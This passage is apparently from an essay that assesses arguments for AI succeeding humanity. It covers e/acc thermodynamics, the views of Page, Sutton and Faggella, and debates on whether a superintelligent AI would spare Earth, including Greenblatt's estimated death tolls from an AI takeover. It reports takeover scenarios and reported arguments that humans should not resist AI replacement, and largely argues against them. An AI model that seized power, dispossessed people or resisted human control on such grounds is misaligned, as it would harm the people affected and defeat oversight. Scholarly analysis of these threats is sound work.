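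England describes some experiments as tentative support for his ideas. In one, researchers applied a high voltage to 40 conducting beads in oil, and the beads tended to form branches that dissipated energy faster. In another, silver particles that assembled under laser light formed clumps whose optical response had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* later reported that the first tests of his ideas about the origin of life appeared to show how order can arise.

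But the equation compares a process with its own reverse. It implies that a log is far more likely to burn to ash than the ash is to turn back into a log, but not that the log will catch fire. Coal can keep its free energy underground for 300 million years. To compare two different outcomes, England also has to consider how easily the system can reach each one. He assumes that a vast number of outcomes are equally easy to reach, and calls this a "speculative hypothesis" that researchers must test case by case.

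He also warns that a system that has absorbed a lot of energy may not keep absorbing it. A wine glass that vibrates strongly enough will shatter, and the pieces will no longer ring. He therefore says that one cannot generally assume that dissipation increases over time.

Verdon's claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures with more energy capture goes well beyond this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the core of e/acc as a similar claim, that thermodynamics favours ever more complex and intelligent life. England is also more cautious in his vocabulary. He avoids the word "consciousness" as too loaded, according to Nautilus's *How Do You Say Life in Physics?* (2016), whereas *Notes* suggests that consciousness emerges once intelligence passes a certain threshold.

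History better supports a weaker claim. Life has spread over most of the Earth, and industrial societies use far more energy than earlier ones did. These trends might well continue, but that wouldn't mean anyone should help them along.

### From a tendency to a duty

A reader's comment on *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that would not be a reason to let her die. Similarly, the stars will eventually burn out, but nobody has a duty to make them burn out sooner. If growth is inevitable, it doesn't need our help, and if we can prevent it, we need a reason other than thermodynamics to let it happen.

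In July 2026, Verdon offered such a reason on the podcast Manifold, telling its host, the physicist Steve Hsu, that people must "accelerate or die" because those who stand still lose out to those who adapt. Because this is advice about survival, it matters who survives, and people who want humanity to last have no reason to build machines that will replace it. Verdon says his own aim is to make civilisation last as long as possible, while being impartial about who belongs to it. But if a person's descendants all die out, they meet the fate he warns about even if a machine civilisation survives.

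Using more energy is also not always the best way to survive. Some microbes under the seabed live for extremely long periods on almost no energy. Two rival countries might likewise be safer if both developed AI slowly, even though each would fear falling behind. Verdon replies that China and the United States would secretly break any agreement to pause, and that enforcing a pause would take a world government with the power to control everyone. These are serious objections to a pause, but they are political and don't depend on dissipative adaptation.

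### Whether energy use measures value

Verdon told Manifold that suffering is not "an objective thing" in physics, and that capturing free energy is a better measure of progress. He sees pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely a creature is to persist. He argues that maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs, a common objection.

Joules are easier to measure than suffering, but that doesn't make them more important. Physics has no equation for either suffering or progress. If pain matters only as a signal about survival, there is no reason to give an anaesthetic to a patient who would survive the operation equally well without one.

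Suppose that a complete Dyson swarm powers nothing but electric heaters in an otherwise empty solar system. Verdon measures civilisations by the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by the power they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses *P* watts has a rating of

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10.

Humanity's present power use gives it a rating of 0.73 on Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. Heaters that used the Sun's whole output would have a rating of 2.06, even if nobody benefited from them. The scale is also misleading on Earth. If better insulation and engines let everyone live just as well on half the power, humanity's rating would fall to 0.70.

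Verdon partly answers this by multiplying the power a civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and calling the result "the ultimate good". By this measure the heaters are worthless, and greater efficiency counts as an improvement. But brilliant computers that felt nothing would score very highly, even if they only proved theorems that nobody would ever read.

*Notes* says we need not worry about such "zombie" intelligence because conscious minds would outcompete it. It gives no evidence for this, and a mind that used no energy on feelings might well have the advantage. The reply also seems to accept that a universe of zombies would be bad, however much energy they captured. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. If so, energy is valuable mainly for the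 conscious lives it supports, and it is hard to see why suffering in those lives should not matter too.

Andreessen's manifesto avoids much of this problem because he wants more energy so that more people can live, and live better, a goal he can defend without appealing to thermodynamics.

### What supporters expect to happen to humans

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls accelerationists who expect AI to replace humanity "honest extinctionists". They think technology has been good for humans because humans had a monopoly on intelligence, and that AI will end that monopoly. Some add that "we" can survive by improving ourselves, but the essay suggests that this may also amount to replacing humanity.

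Verdon expects many kinds of successor. On Manifold, he described people who change their genes with AI's help, people who merge with machines, and purely synthetic beings with no connection to humans. He said people who remain as they are would gradually "die out". He says he is at peace with all these paths and hopes humans and AIs can live in symbiosis. Hsu asked him about people who feel that nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution favours it, but that people should also look at the system as a whole.

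Andreessen speaks of abundance and treats AI as a tool. In Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he describes AI more as a way to augment people's thinking than as a replacement technology. A month later, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he argues that it will expand what humans can do rather than replace them.

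Other supporters say that superintelligent AI will leave Earth alone because space is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare Earth unless it cares about something there.

### What changed by 2026

Verdon has softened his views on government more than his views on human replacement. He told Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental" character who took the opposite extreme from people worried about AI to shift the debate. He used to favour complete decentralisation but now thinks some central control is necessary. He might eventually accept some regulation of AI, although he thinks none is best for now.

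Verdon has also debated Vitalik Buterin, the more cautious founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), published by Andreessen's firm, a16z, they discuss whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. But "accelerate or die" is at least as harsh as anything in *Notes*, and Verdon still measures progress by energy. He now also wants human culture to support the "persistence of machines".

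Andreessen has not retreated either. He discussed e/acc's thermodynamic roots in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), and in January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 discussion. In recent interviews, he has emphasized benefits to humans even more.

### What AI could take

E/acc mostly recommends expansion, since most of the energy it wants to capture is in places nobody uses. Andreessen's settlers and Verdon's synthetic minds could both live on the light of distant stars without taking anything from people on Earth. The claim that AI will leave Earth alone also describes expansion, but it is only a prediction. If it proved wrong, we would still not know whether AI had a right to the planet.

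If energy capture is the measure of what is good, an AI that could get more intelligence from a farm's sunlight than the farmer does would have a reason to take the farm, and the farmer's refusal would not matter. Verdon says we can choose not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, but if growth is the only goal, any suffering that speeds it up is necessary.

E/acc's praise of markets conflicts with the idea that whoever can use resources better may simply take them. In a market, someone who could use a farm better has to make an offer, and the farmer can turn it down. Verdon also wants everyone to own a personal AI and the computer it runs on, so that no company or government can dominate the rest. This would give people some protection against dispossession, but it doesn't follow from thermodynamics, since organisms also capture energy by force, as a lion does when it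 eats an antelope.

Verdon could reply that secure property helps civilisation grow because people work and invest more when they can keep what they earn. This is a good reason to respect human property as long as growth depends on human work. If AI did nearly all the work and investing, seizing people's farms might no longer slow growth. An accelerationist who still opposed the seizure would have to care about the farmers for some reason other than growth.

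## Page, Sutton and Faggella on AI as humanity's successor

Verdon welcomes synthetic minds because they could capture more energy. Three other prominent advocates of AI successors appeal more to fairness and to humanity's small place in the universe. They are Larry Page, a co-founder of Google; Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher; and Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who organises meetings on the subject. Journalists often describe them as successionists, people who think AI should replace humanity or that it would be good if it did.

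The label combines four separate claims: that AI will succeed humanity, that this would be good, that people should not resist it, and that it is permissible for AI to get rid of people in the process. Only the last would justify dispossessing people, and Page, Sutton and Faggella say less about it than about the others.

### What Page told Musk in 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark was at a party in Napa Valley in July 2015 when Page and Elon Musk argued about AI into the early hours. According to Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do so. He also thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital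 life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is made of silicon rather than carbon.

Earlier that evening, Page had called the question of whether machines would be conscious a red herring. This is hard to reconcile with his accusation, because keeping a machine as a tool wrongs it only if it can feel or want something. The accusation therefore holds only if digital minds have interests of some kind, whether or not these require consciousness.

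In Tegmark's account, Page says that digital life is the next step, that it is desirable and that people should not stop it. He does not say that it should be allowed to remove anyone. His point about the galaxy supports expansion into places where nobody lives, and resembles Moravec's observation that small probes travel through space more easily than people.

Later retellings are harsher. A 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, sums up Page's position as "let the best minds win", a phrase that is not in Tegmark's description of the argument. The Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* says that Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". If the report is accurate, Page was remarkably relaxed about the danger. That would not show that he approved of extinction,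 since he may have found the worry silly because he expected everything to go well.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025. That September he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
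2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. Patel accepted every step of Sutton's argument, but two of them are open to doubt. Governments can restrict a technology without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreeing to restrict AI would be much harder because AI is so much more useful than those chemicals, but it would not be impossible.

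The last step is also not obvious. The most intelligent people do not run the world, because power also comes from numbers, organisation, weapons and law. AI systems might have all of these, but they would gain power only if they or their owners sought it and nobody stopped them.

Because the conclusion includes augmented humans, it could come true without AI replacing anyone. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that Silicon Valley is divided between people who want autonomous AIs to take over and people who want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out either way, because posthumans would see them as useless and as wasting resources that superior minds could use. This is a better-use argument, but one that Torres predicts future posthumans would make. Torres also concedes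 that some advocates of enhancement want ordinary humans and posthumans to coexist.

Like Moravec's forecasts, Sutton's argument would not justify the outcome even if it were sound. Sutton once asked why AI should not be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them. One answer is that being good at gaining power is poor evidence that an agent will use it well. Price accuses the successionists of reviving the idea that might makes right, and the fourth step of Sutton's argument does lend itself to that reading if one takes it as a justification.

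### Whether Sutton thinks people should welcome it

Sutton told Patel that succession would be one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. In his account, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things that can themselves design. He said that parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but the makers of AI would understand it and could change it. He said we can choose to regard AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of them, or to be horrified.

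Sutton (2026) still holds this view. In *The future of AI*, a talk given in February 2026, he called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and said people should embrace it with courage and pride.

But Sutton does not claim that every succession would be good. He told Patel that outcomes could be good, less good or bad, and that he is open to change partly because he thinks the world is in a "pretty bad" state. Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s still had reason to ask what kind of change was coming. He added that human successors could be bad too, since nobody should want to hand power to a generation of Nazis. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. There may not be, but parents teach children to be honest without waiting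 for universal agreement.

Sutton has also said that "we should not resist succession". *Can Humanity Survive AI* and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quote this alongside his statement that AI could "displace us from existence". The second phrase comes from a passage in which Moravec advised humans to bow out once they could no longer contribute. It is a warning about what might happen, not a claim that machines would be entitled to do it.

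The idea of free AI is the main thing Sutton wants people to stop resisting. At a 2023 University of Toronto event, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton said it is arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so people and AIs might too, and that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. He named self-driving cars as an exception.

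Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this, and said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have wiped out many species, including the moa and the great auk, rarely out of hatred but because they wanted meat, feathers or land. An AI that had other uses for farmland could do the same to people. Sutton's comparison with citizens is a better basis for protecting people than the historical claim, because citizens may pursue their own goals but may not take their neighbours' houses.

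### Whether Sutton would accept the loss of humanity

In a 2015 talk quoted in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life". For the 2025 essay, Price similarly asked him whether he would be at peace with it if the AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct. He thought it would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

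Sutton's remark is a better-use argument on the largest possible scale, and it comes closer to accepting dispossession than anything Tegmark attributes to Page. But Sutton was saying how he would feel if a condition were true, not that it is true. In the interview with Patel, published a few weeks earlier, he said that people should want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed", and called this a very important point.

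A person can prefer voluntary change and still think that extinction would not be the worst outcome. The two remarks conflict only when someone has to act on them. If AIs could improve the universe by killing people who refused to go, Sutton's remark to Patel counts against doing so, while his remark to Price seems to allow it. He doesn't say which would take priority. If consent is just one good thing among many, a good enough universe could outweigh it.

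It is also hard to see how people could hold the universe back merely by living on Earth. They might do so by controlling every AI and forbidding any to leave, but then letting the AIs leave would solve the problem without anyone having to die.

Sutton warned Patel against "entitlement", the feeling that humans should always have things their way because they were here first. This is a fair objection to claiming the whole galaxy for humanity because humans evolved in it, but a weak one to people wanting to keep their homes. They live in their homes, need them, and would have a claim to them even if another species had arrived on Earth first.

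### Faggella's worthy successor

Page and Sutton expect that free AIs would probably be worth having, while Faggella makes worthiness a condition for AI to succeed humanity. A 2025 *Wired* report on his San Francisco symposium, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives his definition of a "worthy successor": an AI so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide how life develops from then on. He told the reporter that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

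At the symposium, Faggella said that such a successor must be conscious and must have autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep evolving and to generate new kinds of experience. Requiring consciousness rules out the brilliant but unfeeling computers that would count as progress by Verdon's measure. Faggella has also called the present race to build superhuman AI reckless, so he is not simply asking companies to go faster.

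The journalist Sigal Samuel heard Faggella speak at a second symposium, in New York in September 2025, and described the talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to the flame of a torch that humanity carries. If AI could spread the flame much further, and create bliss and other forms of value that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The metaphor supports replacing humanity less than he wants, because one torch can light another without going out.

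Faggella says that a successor should have more "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like the spark of life. According to Shapiro, Faggella believes we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The vagueness of "potentia" has a purpose, because maximising an exactly defined measure tends to produce absurd results. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and random noise scores highest. But without an exact definition, it is hard to show that an AI has more potentia than eight billion people do.

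Faggella clearly asserts that succession by a worthy AI would be good and that humans should not insist on ruling forever. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay, as reported in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he says crudely that the permanent home of all moral value will not be "opposable thumbs". It is less clear whether he thinks AI may remove people who object, because stepping aside is voluntary and his definition covers who decides the future but not who may stay alive.

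Much depends on who "you" refers to in Faggella's definition. If everyone has to gladly prefer the AI, then a single refusal would stop the handover, and his condition is one of the strictest in this literature. If only Faggella and his guests have to prefer it, they would be giving away other people's future along with their own. Requiring a majority is a middle option, but a majority has no right to give away a minority's lives or homes just because it admires the AI.

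The condition is also hard to check. An unworthy AI that wanted power would have good reason to appear wise and conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. If it were persuasive enough, it could make people gladly prefer it, even though that preference was supposed to show its worth. People might be unable to take power back, so anyone who accepts Faggella's definition has a strong reason to wait.

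### How far the view has spread

About 100 people attended the San Francisco symposium, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. In New York, Samuel met people from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told her that he would accept the end of humanity because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs, which have learned from human writing. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make the transition.

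Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. Her evidence shows that it has reached influential places, but people who accept an invitation to such an event are not a representative sample of their employers' staff, and some attended in order to disagree. When the former congressman Brad Carson told the New York audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella, the organiser, acknowledged that they were in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with Carson.

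In Price's essay, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often hears researchers complain that people are infected with a "mind virus" that makes them favour humans over AI. He has also heard at conferences that having children makes people too committed to their species. He thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Teslo (2026), writing about San Francisco in *Handing over humanity*, has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place, but also does not think the position is common.

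The AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that such ideas appeal to people because they relieve a painful conflict. People who build AI, or watch others build it, may fear that it will end in disaster, and believing that replacement is heroic or inevitable lets them stop being afraid. This may well explain why some people adopt these ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false, just as calling attachment to humans a mind virus doesn't show that the attachment is a mistake.

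Musk's views are hard to classify. He argued against Page in 2015, but in October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity, and Teslo thinks that Musk has made peace with the possibility. Read literally, the post welcomes only expansion, not replacement, since a bootloader usually stays on the machine after it has done its job.

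### Giving AI control without replacing people

A much more common proposal, sometimes called "handover", is that humanity should survive but let a superintelligent AI direct its future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says that it is extremely unpopular with the public. The figure is not a survey result, and it does not measure how many people would accept human extinction.

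Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees favour handing authority to superintelligent systems in many cases. Executives at Meta and OpenAI have publicly rejected the idea. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes.

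Supporters of handing control to AI compare it to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Similarly, an AI might be far better than people at running hospitals or power stations without having any say in what people should want from them.

Handing control to an AI would not by itself kill or evict anyone, but it would let the AI change taxes, property rights and perhaps the use of land, and people might no longer be able to refuse. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay Teslo discusses, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human interests. Teslo asks how anyone could be satisfied of that, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. If the AI later decided that successors could make better use of the Earth, what happened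 to the people living there would depend entirely on the values its makers had given it.

### What rejecting speciesism supports

In animal ethics, speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Rejecting it for AI means that if a digital mind and a human would suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. This view would make it hard to defend owning digital minds or deleting them whenever convenient. Sutton asked Price whether parents would want a button that could turn off a misbehaving child, and his question deserves a serious answer if AIs are persons.

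But giving human and AI well-being equal weight does not give AIs priority. Suppose a farmer gets 10 units of well-being from a field and an AI would also get 10. Equal treatment gives no reason to transfer the field. If the AI would get 15, someone who always maximises well-being would transfer it, but they would also transfer it to another human who would get 15. The reason for taking the field depends on maximising well-being, not on whether the farmer is prejudiced against silicon.

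Treating AIs and humans equally is a reason not to let AIs take what humans own. The law doesn't let you take your neighbour's farm by proving that you are cleverer or would enjoy it more. If AIs have the same standing as people, they can't take it on those grounds either. Anyone who defends such taking must argue either that AIs deserve better treatment than any human gets or that humans should be free to take from one another in the same way, and neither claim follows from Page's complaint.

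Equal treatment could still cost people a great deal, as the example of digital citizens sharing a basic income showed.

### Whether people may prefer their own kind

Some critics defend the partiality that Page objects to. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people care especially about humans because they are human themselves, and need not believe that humans are the most important things in the universe. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans, and thought it fair to ask humans who agreed with the aliens which side they were on.

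Sutton invited Patel's listeners to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". Williams denied that there is any such point of view. Samuel similarly argues that value is always value to someone. This does not exclude AIs, since a good life could be valuable to a digital mind. But it makes Sutton's talk of holding the universe back harder to understand, because only particular beings, not the universe, could lose anything if humans stay. If those beings do not exist yet, it is doubtful that they can demand that anyone give up their home.

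A racist could also ask which side you are on, so loyalty to a group can't justify everything done in its name. Whether such loyalty is acceptable depends on what it leads people to do. Parents may feed their own children first, but not by stealing another child's dinner. Similarly, people can prefer a future with humans in it and decline to hand over what they have, but that doesn't entitle them to enslave AIs or keep every star for themselves.

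These limits also answer the objection that AIs could favor their own kind just as much as humans do. If that preference justified taking whatever one's kind wanted, AIs could claim the Earth on the same principle as humans. The preference, which the AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends, protects humans best when it justifies only keeping what one's kind already has.

Some people feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and others expect that they might one day choose a kind and intelligent AI as their heir instead of having children. People are free to leave their own property to an AI. Opponents compare replacing humanity to replacing a forest with plastic trees that someone has declared more tree-like. Supporters reply that the comparison is unfair because a carefully designed forest could have taller trees and more wildlife than the old one,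 and many people would prefer it. They may be right about forests, but humans facing replacement are more like the forest's inhabitants than its visitors. The new forest's appeal does not settle whether anyone may remove the inhabitants of the old one.

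## What it would cost to leave Earth to humans

AI successors would not need to remove Earth's inhabitants if leaving them alone meant giving up almost nothing. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said AIs will realise that most resources are in space, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Some accelerationists conclude that a superintelligent AI would have no use for the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks such an AI would probably kill everyone, rejects that conclusion, though he agrees that Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light.

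### Seventy-seven dollars from a billionaire

Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's own radius *R*, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance to the Sun. Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's money is $77. He could easily afford to send you that, but he won't, because he has no particular wish to.

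Readers pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. Sending $77 to everyone in the world would also cost him more than $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one inhabited planet to spare. And humans would be asking to keep something, not to receive a gift. These criticisms of the example are fair, but each relies on some further reason for the AI to spare Earth, such as generosity or respect for what people already have. Yudkowsky denies only that the size of the solar system is reason enough.

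Yudkowsky also denies that trade would protect humans. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed to make the same hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country, and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. Similarly, an AI would gain from leaving sunlight to humans only if they could use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with that sunlight itself.

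Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss this expense in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that you could easily keep a pile of 41 stones in your house, but almost certainly don't, and that most people could afford enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to withhold even this unless it cares more about the people than about anything else it could do with the power.

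### How much an AI would have to care

Soares had argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to humans would use up both the Sun and the living things on Earth, since it would not have to choose between them. It might also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by about one part in a billion to one in a trillion. Even a slight preference about humans could therefore determine whether the AI kills them. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100. Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that to help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.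 In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he adds that humans care slightly about the preferences of agents too weak to demand anything.

But having so few resources at stake also makes it easier for a slight dislike of humans to decide the outcome. An AI that gained almost nothing by killing people would still kill them if it slightly preferred a world without them. Christiano acknowledges this and says that small preferences in either direction would matter more than the resources.

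Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. An AI that liked something about human minds might prefer to make a simplified version of it and dispose of the originals. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes much more intelligent, is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether.

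Soares and Christiano disagree partly about which question to answer. Soares asks what a completely indifferent AI would do, while Christiano doubts that an AI would be completely indifferent. Soares does not try to settle whether it would be in his post, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* later described the exchange as "unresolved". Christiano still gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks the most likely cause would be war between powerful AIs, not a shortage of atoms.

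### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AIs have seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions, and estimates how many people would die. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

What people kept would depend on how much the AIs were willing to give up. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. The AIs could use less by boiling the oceans and housing people in a shelter. Scanning people's brains and running their minds as software might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about people might choose one of these last two options, and humanity would then survive but lose the planet. Greenblatt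 counts scanning as death if the person did not consent and would still object after reflection.

He gives an 85% chance that AIs would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, or that someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would pay them to do it. He then gives a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough, for one of three reasons:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay matters to it far more than the resources lost.
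- Several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down, so one that spared humans would lose much of its share to the others.
- The AI never gets around to it, just as human organisations seldom act on very cheap goals that hardly matter to them.

Even slight impatience would make a delay matter far more to an AI. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its whole future by about 0.08%. A patient AI would lose only the galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of range in that month, about one part in 60 billion of those it could reach. The impatient AI's loss would therefore be roughly 50 million times as large.

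Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die if such a takeover happens, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes more than half of the extinction risk to industrial growth, and the rest to fighting during the takeover and to AIs that actively want to harm people. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader who accepted the general argument put the chance that the AIs would care slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15%, partly because training good enough to instil the right kind of concern would probably have prevented the takeover. The gap between 85% and 15% comes from different guesses about the motives of AIs that nobody has built yet, not from different estimates of the resources needed to spare Earth.

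### Why delay costs more than sunlight

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a new superintelligence to start on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant and turn the planet's matter into probes. Christiano thinks that heat and pollution from rapid industrial growth threaten people much more than a Dyson swarm does. Growing more slowly, or moving industry into space sooner, would protect people but take time.

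Earth's stores of energy and coolant are valuable mainly at the beginning. Heating and boiling away all the oceans would absorb about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, which is about six million years of humanity's present energy use but only ten seconds of the Sun's output. Soares recalls, without having checked recently, that burning the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there in a day. If so, burning all life on Earth would supply as much energy as a complete Dyson swarm collects in less than a thousandth of a second.

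The table compares several losses. It uses Bostrom's figures, which imply 10²⁵ human minds per star, and assumes 20 billion reachable galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each.

| What the AI gives up | Share of all reachable starlight | Human-equivalent minds it could have run |
|---|---|---|
| 800 billion watts, enough to run human bodies | 10⁻³⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Earth's sunlight | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| All the Sun's light | 5 × 10⁻²² | 10²⁵ |
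| One month, at three galaxies lost per year | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁵ |

A month's delay loses more of the universe's resources than giving up ten billion Suns would. Anyone who wants as many minds as possible should therefore object far more to waiting than to leaving Earth its sunlight.

Keeping Earth habitable might also take much more than a hole in the swarm. Yudkowsky and Soares note that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the builders would have to keep the gap moving with the planet. Even then, the swarm's waste heat could kill everyone on Earth. The partial swarm that Peters proposed to limit the warming covers 22% of the sphere and supplies 4% of the Sun's output. At that rate a complete swarm would supply about 18%, so builders who stopped at 22% to protect Earth would give up more than three quarters of the possible electricity. They would give up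 far less if they could aim the waste heat away from Earth. Either way, they would lose at most the output of one star, which is far less than they would lose from a month's delay.

### What an AI would do and what it may do

Yudkowsky's $77 and Christiano's trillionth are both part of predictions about what AIs will want, so neither figure shows what an AI would be justified in taking. An AI that wanted only to make paper clips might well take Earth's sunlight, but no better-use argument would support that, because nobody thinks paper clips are worth more than people.

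Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI would take Earth from humans, but they don't defend it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they understand the worry about anti-AI "speciesism" and are not claiming that humans are good and AIs bad. But they think rushing to build superintelligence would ruin the hopes many technologists have for it and kill people who "deserve life and happiness and freedom too".

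If an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, it needs only a little concern for humans to do so. It also couldn't justify taking Earth as a necessity, the way a starving person can justify stealing bread. It could still argue that the sunlight would do more good elsewhere, and the strength of that argument depends on how one measures the good.

### Share and number

Multiplying Bostrom's 10²⁵ minds by Earth's share of the light gives the number that Earth's sunlight could support:

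10²⁵ × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4.5 × 10¹⁵ minds from Earth's share

4.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 560,000 minds for each living person

The cost of leaving Earth its light is therefore negligible as a share and enormous as a number.

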